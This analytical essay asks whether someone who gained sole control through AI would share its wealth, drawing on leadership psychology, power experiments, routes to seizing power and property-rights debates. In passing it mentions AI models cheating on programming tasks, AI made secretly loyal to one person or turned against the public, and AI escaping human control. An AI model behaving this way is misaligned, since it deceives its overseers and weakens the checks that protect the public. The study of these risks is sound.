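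A ruthless winner might still share. Suppose that 1% of people are ruthless, and that half of ruthless winners would share, compared with nine-tenths of other winners. If ruthless people are no more likely to win than others, the chance of sharing is just under 90%. It falls to 83% if they are 20 times as likely to win, and to 70% if they are 100 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but they show that selection for ruthlessness lowers the chance of sharing only to the extent that ruthless people are less generous.

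### What Davidson expects of a usurper

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking it would be worse for a person to take over the world using AI than for an AI system to take over by itself. He calls the piece a "rough research note" and warns that he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson thinks people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that whoever seized power for himself and a small group would probably have dark-triad traits. The dark triad is psychologists' name for narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness), in forms too mild to count as a disorder.

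He also gives a reason for hope, much like the one 80,000 Hours gives about repression. People with these traits often treat others badly for some gain, and a secure ruler with every material comfort would have much less to gain. This doesn't help with sadists or people seeking revenge, who want the suffering itself. A long and bitter struggle for control would also leave the winner with more people to take revenge on.

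The three traits affect sharing differently. A manipulative ruler has little reason to cheat people who have nothing he wants. A narcissist wants admiration and could win a lot of it with gifts. But a callous ruler puts almost no weight on other people's welfare, so having no reason to rob them would not give him a reason to feed them.

Someone who seizes power need not be selfish. Davidson, writing mainly about AI, says that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. A person who wanted everyone to flourish might seize power because the rules seemed to prevent this. They might then share very generously, but someone that sure of their cause could also be a fanatic.

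### Who gets ahead at work

Most evidence on dark traits and leadership comes from ordinary workplaces. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation was weak among men and practically absent among women. Leaders with these tendencies were also slightly less effective. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

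A weak correlation can matter more in a contest that very few people win, but perhaps not much more. Suppose the correlation between psychopathic tendencies and success is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and that both follow a bell curve. In a contest that only one person in a million wins, about 3% of the winners would come from the most psychopathic 1% of the population. The correlation would have to be nearly 0.3 for that figure to reach 17%, as in the first example. So if a struggle over AI worked like a very competitive promotion, assuming the 20-fold advantage would be too pessimistic.

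Some dark traits may be more useful than others for gaining power. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) separates the psychopathic traits that might help a leader, fearlessness and social dominance, from others such as poor impulse control and lack of guilt. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) reports an internet survey of 3,388 people in which psychopathic traits, especially those linked to fearless dominance, were moderately associated with holding management posts. The respondents rated themselves, and bold people may exaggerate. Boldness is also less worrying than callousness, since a fearless person can be kind.

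Narcissism may matter more than psychopathy in determining who gains control. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reviews earlier research and reports a clear link between narcissism and becoming a leader. Psychopathy was linked to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. Of the three dark triad traits, narcissism is probably the easiest to reconcile with giving, as long as recipients are willing to show admiration.

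These studies mostly look at people who already have jobs and titles, so they can't easily show whether the trait or the job came first. Anderson, Sharps and Soto (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, avoided this problem by measuring people's personalities before they started their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Selfish, aggressive and manipulative people had no advantage in gaining power. Their more dominant behaviour helped them, but they were also less cooperative and generous towards colleagues, which cancelled the benefit (Medical Xpress, 2020). Anderson cautioned that the results don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too.

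AI could remove that obstacle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson pointed out that hundreds of people help to develop a leading AI model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If obedient AI systems did those people's jobs, the person in charge could make the attempt without involving anyone else. A selfish contender who no longer needed colleagues would keep the benefits of dominance without being held back by his lack of friends.

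He would still have to reach the top before AI could replace those colleagues. If labour-replacing AI came soon, the people best placed to control it would be company heads and politicians who had risen while they still needed allies. Anderson's results are mildly reassuring about them, but much less so about anyone who later pushed them out.

### Able politicians

Elections can select for ability. Economists had reason to expect the opposite, because able people give up better-paid careers to enter politics. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, using records of more than 200,000 people who stood for national or municipal office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. For men born from 1951 to 1980, they also had results from the army tests that nearly all young men took at 18 or 19.

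The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the intelligence test, and the average member of parliament scored 0.84 above, higher than about four men in five. Army psychologists had also interviewed many of the men to judge their leadership potential, and mayors scored about as far above average on that measure. Scores rose with each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Family privilege explains little of this, since politicians scored well above their own siblings and the fathers of elected councillors had earned about as much as other Swedish fathers.

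The psychologists rated maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, but not generosity. Ability would help a controller who wanted to organise a good life for everyone, but it would also help one who didn't to hold on to power. Sweden is also an unusually favourable case, because parties choose the candidates and most local politicians serve in their spare time for small payments, so the work may not attract many people who crave power.

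### What power does to its holder

Even a winner who starts out kind might be corrupted by power. Real careers are a poor test of this, because people who were already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

In their first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school acted as leaders, with complete control over how much they and their followers earned. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to provide the follower with 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option to gain 150 points while their followers lost a total of 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose to gain at followers'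 expense.

| Leader's position | Without the extra option | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but two other things changed along with power. First, the total harm stayed the same when a leader had more followers, so three followers lost 20 points each where a single follower would have lost 60. Leaders may have felt less guilty about harming several people a little than one person a lot. Second, the extra option offered three times as much money, which could tempt someone whose character had not changed. Still, a controller of AI could also spread losses thinly over billions of people.

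The second experiment first asked students what a responsible leader would do, and only 3% chose the option that harmed followers. The experimenters then told everyone the result and had 168 leaders play 15 rounds. They gave some leaders more power by adding two followers after the fifth round and the extra option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed harming followers, 19% of those given more power never harmed them in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the others.

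Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. That effect was larger in leaders with more testosterone, though this finding comes from one group of students and is too weak a basis for choosing leaders. The honesty result is more troubling because it suggests that choosing a decent person may not be enough to prevent the effect.

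Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A leader who breaks a social norm gains money but feels some discomfort, and power weakens the discomfort. He breaks the norm when the gain matters more to him than the discomfort. The students had uses for the money, whereas a controller whose wants were nearly satisfied would gain almost nothing from a little more. Abundance therefore reduces the temptation while power reduces the discomfort, and the outcome depends on which shrinks faster. If the controller values each extra dollar as much as the last, the temptation doesn't shrink. The model also applies only if his society expects him to share, because otherwise he has no norm to break.

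The effect of power on those who win it could matter more than how many of them were ruthless to begin with. If 17% of winners were ruthless and power then made a quarter of the others ruthless too, the total would be 38%. If only 1% were ruthless at first, the total would still be 26%. Nobody knows what proportion power would actually corrupt, since these students held it for one session and a controller might hold it for life.

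### Four ways to the top

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could help someone seize a country by staging a military coup, building a private force, or winning office and then removing the limits on its power. A company could also win control commercially, and someone might reluctantly accept control to stop a more dangerous rival. Different traits help a contender on each route.

| Route | What helps a contender | Who could stop him |
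|---|---|---|
| Coup or private force | Secrecy, nerve, willingness to use violence | Soldiers and staff, unless machines have replaced them |
| Commercial race | Speed, appetite for risk, skill at raising money and hiring | Investors, employees, regulators |
| Election, then removing limits | Popular appeal, then contempt for the rules | Voters and parties at first, courts later |
| Reluctant acceptance | Good judgement about the rival, or a talent for self-deception | Anyone able to check whether the danger is real |

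Coups probably favour ruthless people most, because people with scruples rarely attempt one. More than 200 coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. A plotter with an AI-run army would not have to persuade anybody, but he would have to trust the AI not to turn on him. The fear that it might would deter cautious plotters and leave reckless ones.

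A company could gain control without anyone deciding to betray the public. 80,000 Hours imagines a firm, Apex AI, whose systems advise an American government council. By 2035 its executives could take over the council but don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions. People could reach that position through many ordinary business decisions, so this route may select less for cruelty than a coup does, though it selects more for willingness to keep going when others would stop. The winners might also have made generous promises on the way up, as Anthropic's founders have.

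A politician who ends up ruling alone first has to win over voters and usually a party, a process that in Sweden favours able people. He then has to be willing to remove the courts, journalists and opponents who can restrain him, which most elected leaders never try to do. Davidson gives the example of Hugo Chávez, who won office in Venezuela after about 40 years of fairly healthy democracy and dismantled most of the limits on his power over the next decade or two. Such a ruler may want to stay popular, which gives him a reason to share, at least with his own supporters.

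Reluctant acceptance sounds like the best route for recipients, and 80,000 Hours mentions it among its reasons for hope. But every contender in a race can say that somebody worse will win if he stops, and many will believe it. If they all say it, outsiders can't use the claim to pick out the sincere ones. A contender would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting limits while he was still free to refuse them, such as letting outsiders check his AI systems for secret loyalty to him.

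### What restraint costs

Recipients should probably want the winner to be someone who would stop work on a dangerous AI system, even at the risk of losing. But if stopping usually means giving up the lead, such people will usually lose the race.

How much of its lead a company loses by pausing depends heavily on when it pauses. Davidson expects the first company to automate AI research to speed up sharply, so a small lead could quickly become very large. Suppose a company is three weeks ahead of its rival and is about to automate its research, which will make it ten times as fast. If it doesn't pause, it does 30 weeks' worth of research at the old speed before the rival automates too. If it pauses for two weeks, it does only ten weeks' worth. If it pauses for four weeks, the rival automates first. A year earlier, when neither company could speed up like this, the leader might have made up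 for the same four-week pause with a few good hires.

If an AI company pauses and keeps its lead, that is therefore only limited evidence that a company can hold back without falling behind. Its rivals may have paused too. Delaying a release is even weaker evidence, because the company can keep using and improving the model in private. Even a company that stopped training while its rivals continued, and stayed ahead, would have shown only that it could keep its lead by stopping at that stage, when a few weeks mattered much less than they might later.

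## Why cheap goods do not bring power to those who receive them

Even if the controller gave everyone a comfortable income, excellent medicine and even a moon of their own, he would still decide whether the income continued, what people could do on their moons and who succeeded him. Growth can provide more goods to share, but each of these questions can still have only one final decision.

### Giving away votes

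If the controller holds all 100 votes on a council that decides by majority, he can give away 49 and still win every vote, so the recipients never prevail when they disagree with him. If he gives away a 50th, they can block his plans by voting together, and with a 51st they can overrule him. These thresholds are the same however large a territory the council governs.

In the abundance argument, growth shrinks *R*, the value to the controller of the resources given away. Losing control is part of *K*, the other losses from giving, and this loss may grow with wealth because more depends on each decision. A controller's willingness to give away material wealth, even moons, is therefore weak evidence that it would give away votes or vetoes. Anthropic's founders, for example, can give away almost all their ordinary shares and still have just over half the votes.

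A controller who wanted power only to secure his own comfort might give it up once he felt safe. But he would have to trust the new decision-makers to leave him alone, and a controller who enjoyed his rank would have another reason to keep power.

Some kinds of power do grow with resources. If everyone gets a moon, everyone can also run one, without limiting what the controller does with his galaxies. Many people would have more freedom in their daily lives than they do now. But even a generous controller might keep the right to intervene. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a single star system left entirely alone might create suffering on a vast scale or, if physics allows it, destroy everybody else.

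Owning things also brings influence over other people. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* wrote, "Property is power," and pointed out that the rich can pay to get laws passed. As in the earlier contests between rivals, the outcome depends on how much each side owns compared with the other. If eight billion recipients together owned 1% of everything and the controller owned the rest, they would have a 1% chance of beating him in the mildest contest and practically none in a more decisive one, however rich everybody was.

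### Why states came to serve their people

Laine gives three reasons why states care more about their people than they did a few centuries ago. Enlightenment ideas gave more weight to the individual. States also became rich enough to give the poor serious help, which would have bankrupted most pre-industrial societies. And, as Duvenaud also argues, states began to benefit from having free, educated and prosperous people.

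A feudal ruler did best by taking what he could from illiterate peasants and spending much of it on war. An industrial state needed workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave people leverage. Workers could strike, soldiers could threaten a coup, and anyone could argue that investing in the population would make the country stronger in ten years. Trammell and Ho add that industry also helped workers organise by bringing them together in cities and making it worth teaching them to read.

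Labour-replacing AI would make states even richer, and Laine expects it to affect moral beliefs in complicated ways. But states would no longer need their people. Laine doesn't predict a return to feudalism, because people whose work was worthless would be irrelevant to a ruler's power, and he would have no reason to exploit them.

People without money would also lose the chance to gain influence by being exceptionally good at something. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. Laine attributes this to how hard it is, even with money, to find and win over exceptional people. Exceptional AI would remove that difficulty because its owner could copy it. A recipient with a comfortable income and a brilliant idea would compete with owners who could set thousands of AI systems to work on equally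 good ideas.

Pensioners are the best evidence against Laine's account, since they keep their pensions and their votes long after employers stop needing them. But the workers whose taxes pay for pensions expect to be old one day, and they still have the leverage to defend them. After full automation, no such group would exist. Pensions show that a society can go on supporting people it doesn't need, but not that people can keep their power when the state needs none of them.

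Laine thinks democracy is the best thing people have in their favour, but notes that only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

### A gift that nothing holds in place

Employers have a reason to keep paying wages, because they lose the work if they stop. Someone who controls AI-produced goods and gives some away gets no work in return, so he loses very little by stopping, unless he enjoys giving or cares about his reputation. If the gift is a tiny share of his wealth, he also saves very little by stopping, so he has hardly any selfish reason to continue or to stop. He might stop because the recipients seemed ungrateful or because his beliefs had changed.

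Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the controller changes his mind or that a less generous ruler replaces him. The gift then has an even chance of ending within 69 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, the gift has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A thousand years may not be long for people if medicine has stopped them ageing. A later ruler might resume the gift, but that would help only people who had survived without it.

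OpenAI has already reconsidered a promise to share the gains from AI. It originally limited its investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its non-profit arm. Alexander's 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten describes OpenAI's plan, announced over Christmas 2024, to become a for-profit company with a non-profit attached. An investor had said there was "a lot of talk" of removing the cap. Alexander guessed that the original idea had been to pay out most of the profits as a basic income, whereas the new non-profit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The OpenAI Foundation ended up with a very valuable stake and control of the company, so the public may still gain a great deal, but nobody outside the company had a claim to the basic income that Alexander had imagined.

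### Who would honour a claim to a galaxy

A claim to property might seem safer than a promised gift. In January 2026, writers on AI debated Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people's present investments could one day entitle them to galaxies.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, collects several objections to their assumption that a superintelligent AI would respect human property law. Yudkowsky compared this assumption to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka said that property had certainly not survived changes of this size in the past. Other critics mentioned the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from better-armed Spaniards. They argued that a property title is a database entry that has value only while someone with enough force upholds it.

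Alexander agreed that if AI escapes human control, nobody will own anything. But if it stays under control, he saw a strong possibility that it would follow a published specification, a document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. It might tell the AI to serve its users, obey the law and sometimes defer to a corporate board. A company head who wanted the AI to obey him alone would have to get that change past his colleagues, the shareholders and the government, or conspire with the people who train it. Alexander expected superintelligence to arrive soon after AI that works like a good remote employee, leaving little time for anyone to change this approach. Existing laws and money could then carry over into the new era. He defended this as one of many possible outcomes.

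His critics replied that AI models that cheat on programming tasks have not really absorbed their specifications. One suggested that the head of a company could quietly keep the ability to replace the document, then replace it at the last moment. Another thought a whole company might turn its AI against the public more easily than one person could turn it against the company.

If AI enforces property law because its specification tells it to, then property claims are backed by force, but whoever can change the specification can cancel them. Alexander's case relies on many people being in a position to object. That is a good reason to doubt that a sole controller will emerge, but those people can no longer stop him once he has.

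In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason why property rights might protect people who could not defend their property. Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would afterwards trust that their own property was safe, so people would work and invest less and everyone would be poorer. According to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he wants AI systems to own property too, so that they come to rely on the same system. If some of them robbed humans, the others would then have reason to fear for their own property.

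Assadi accepts that this would not restrain a single AI so far ahead that it did not need anyone else's trust. A single human controller with an obedient AI workforce would be in the same position, because his machines would keep working whatever he took and he would have no partners to frighten away. Property would be safer if a thousand people shared control, although they might respect one another's claims and ignore everybody else's.

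### Living well without a say

This lack of power may matter less than it seems, because most people today have almost no control over the decisions that govern their lives, and many of them live well. If eight billion people voted by tossing coins, any one vote would decide the result about once in 112,000 elections, and the chance would be much smaller in a real election that wasn't so evenly balanced. Someone could reasonably give up such a vote in exchange for an end to disease, ageing and violence.

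Mowshowitz would be delighted to have a thousand times as much as he has now, and for neither him nor the people he loves to age, even if others owned galaxies. His condition is that the political system must be stable. He cites a review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. But those studies are about differences in wealth and don't cover people whose income depends on one man's continuing goodwill. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander also grants that rule by a few rich people raises serious concerns about democracy and freedom, even if nobody is poor.

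People without votes can live well partly because of other people's power. A foreigner in Switzerland cannot vote in national elections, but Swiss voters and courts restrain the officials who deal with her, and she can leave. People might still be able to leave if they lived in space, where Alexander imagined rich people ruling separate colony worlds and competing for subjects by offering better conditions. That could protect people quite well if the rulers wanted subjects and let them go, but a sole controller would face no such competition.

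If more energy lets people live longer, whoever allocates resources also decides how long everyone else lives. A commenter on *Dos Capital* pointed out that people left with 1% of the universe's resources might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. That difference would probably matter to the people dying at the end of the shorter period, even though both periods sound like for ever.

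It can be sensible to prefer comfort to a share of power, as long as the comfort is secure. But recipients with no power cannot make it secure.

### What would make a share last

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce it. The table uses their proposals and adds who could end each one.

| What recipients have | Who could end it | What the controller gives up |
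|---|---|---|
| A yearly gift | The controller | A little money |
| A basic income from an elected government | The government, or a controller strong enough to ignore it | The power to refuse taxes |
| A national wealth fund | Whoever runs the state | Ownership of part of the economy |
| Their own voting shares | Anyone able to override company law | Some control over companies |
| Shares, and switches that shut down machines | Only someone able to disable the switches | The power to run those machines without consent |

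The switches would give people back something like the power to strike, since they could turn off machines as workers once withheld their labour. Trammell and Ho say the idea may be "cartoonish" and would carry immense risks if done badly. If one person in a million worldwide misused a switch, that would be 8,000 people. Switches that worked only when many owners agreed would be safer and more like a real strike.

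Recipients might also sell their power. In the epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, everyone receives a tradable share of cosmic resources. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. It proposes banning the sale of cosmic shares. A commenter on the scenario doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a minority of people. But the danger is real, because each seller gives up very little influence, while a population that has sold all of its influence must again rely on the goodwill of those who hold it.

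Even a share that nobody can sell needs somebody to enforce it. Enforcement is especially hard across space, because millions of years might pass before neighbouring galaxies learned that someone had conquered one of them. Forethought therefore suggests that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI guard that nobody in the new colony could overpower. The guard would protect property, prevent catastrophes and probably inspect every large factory.

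A guard like this could stop a controller from withdrawing his gift, but only if he let it become stronger than he was. Recipients would also lose some privacy, and the guard might enforce a bad rule forever. If every guard had the same design, a single fault could affect them all. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, so recipients would also need protection from whoever controlled the updates. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code.

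Giving recipients this kind of security would still take very little of the controller's wealth, but he would lose the ability to change his mind, and being richer would not make that loss any smaller. He has the best reason to accept it before he has won, while an agreement to share still works as the insurance that Bostrom and colleagues described. A contender with a one-in-five chance of controlling everything might gladly settle for a guaranteed fifth, but once he controls everything, the same agreement would mean giving up four-fifths of it.
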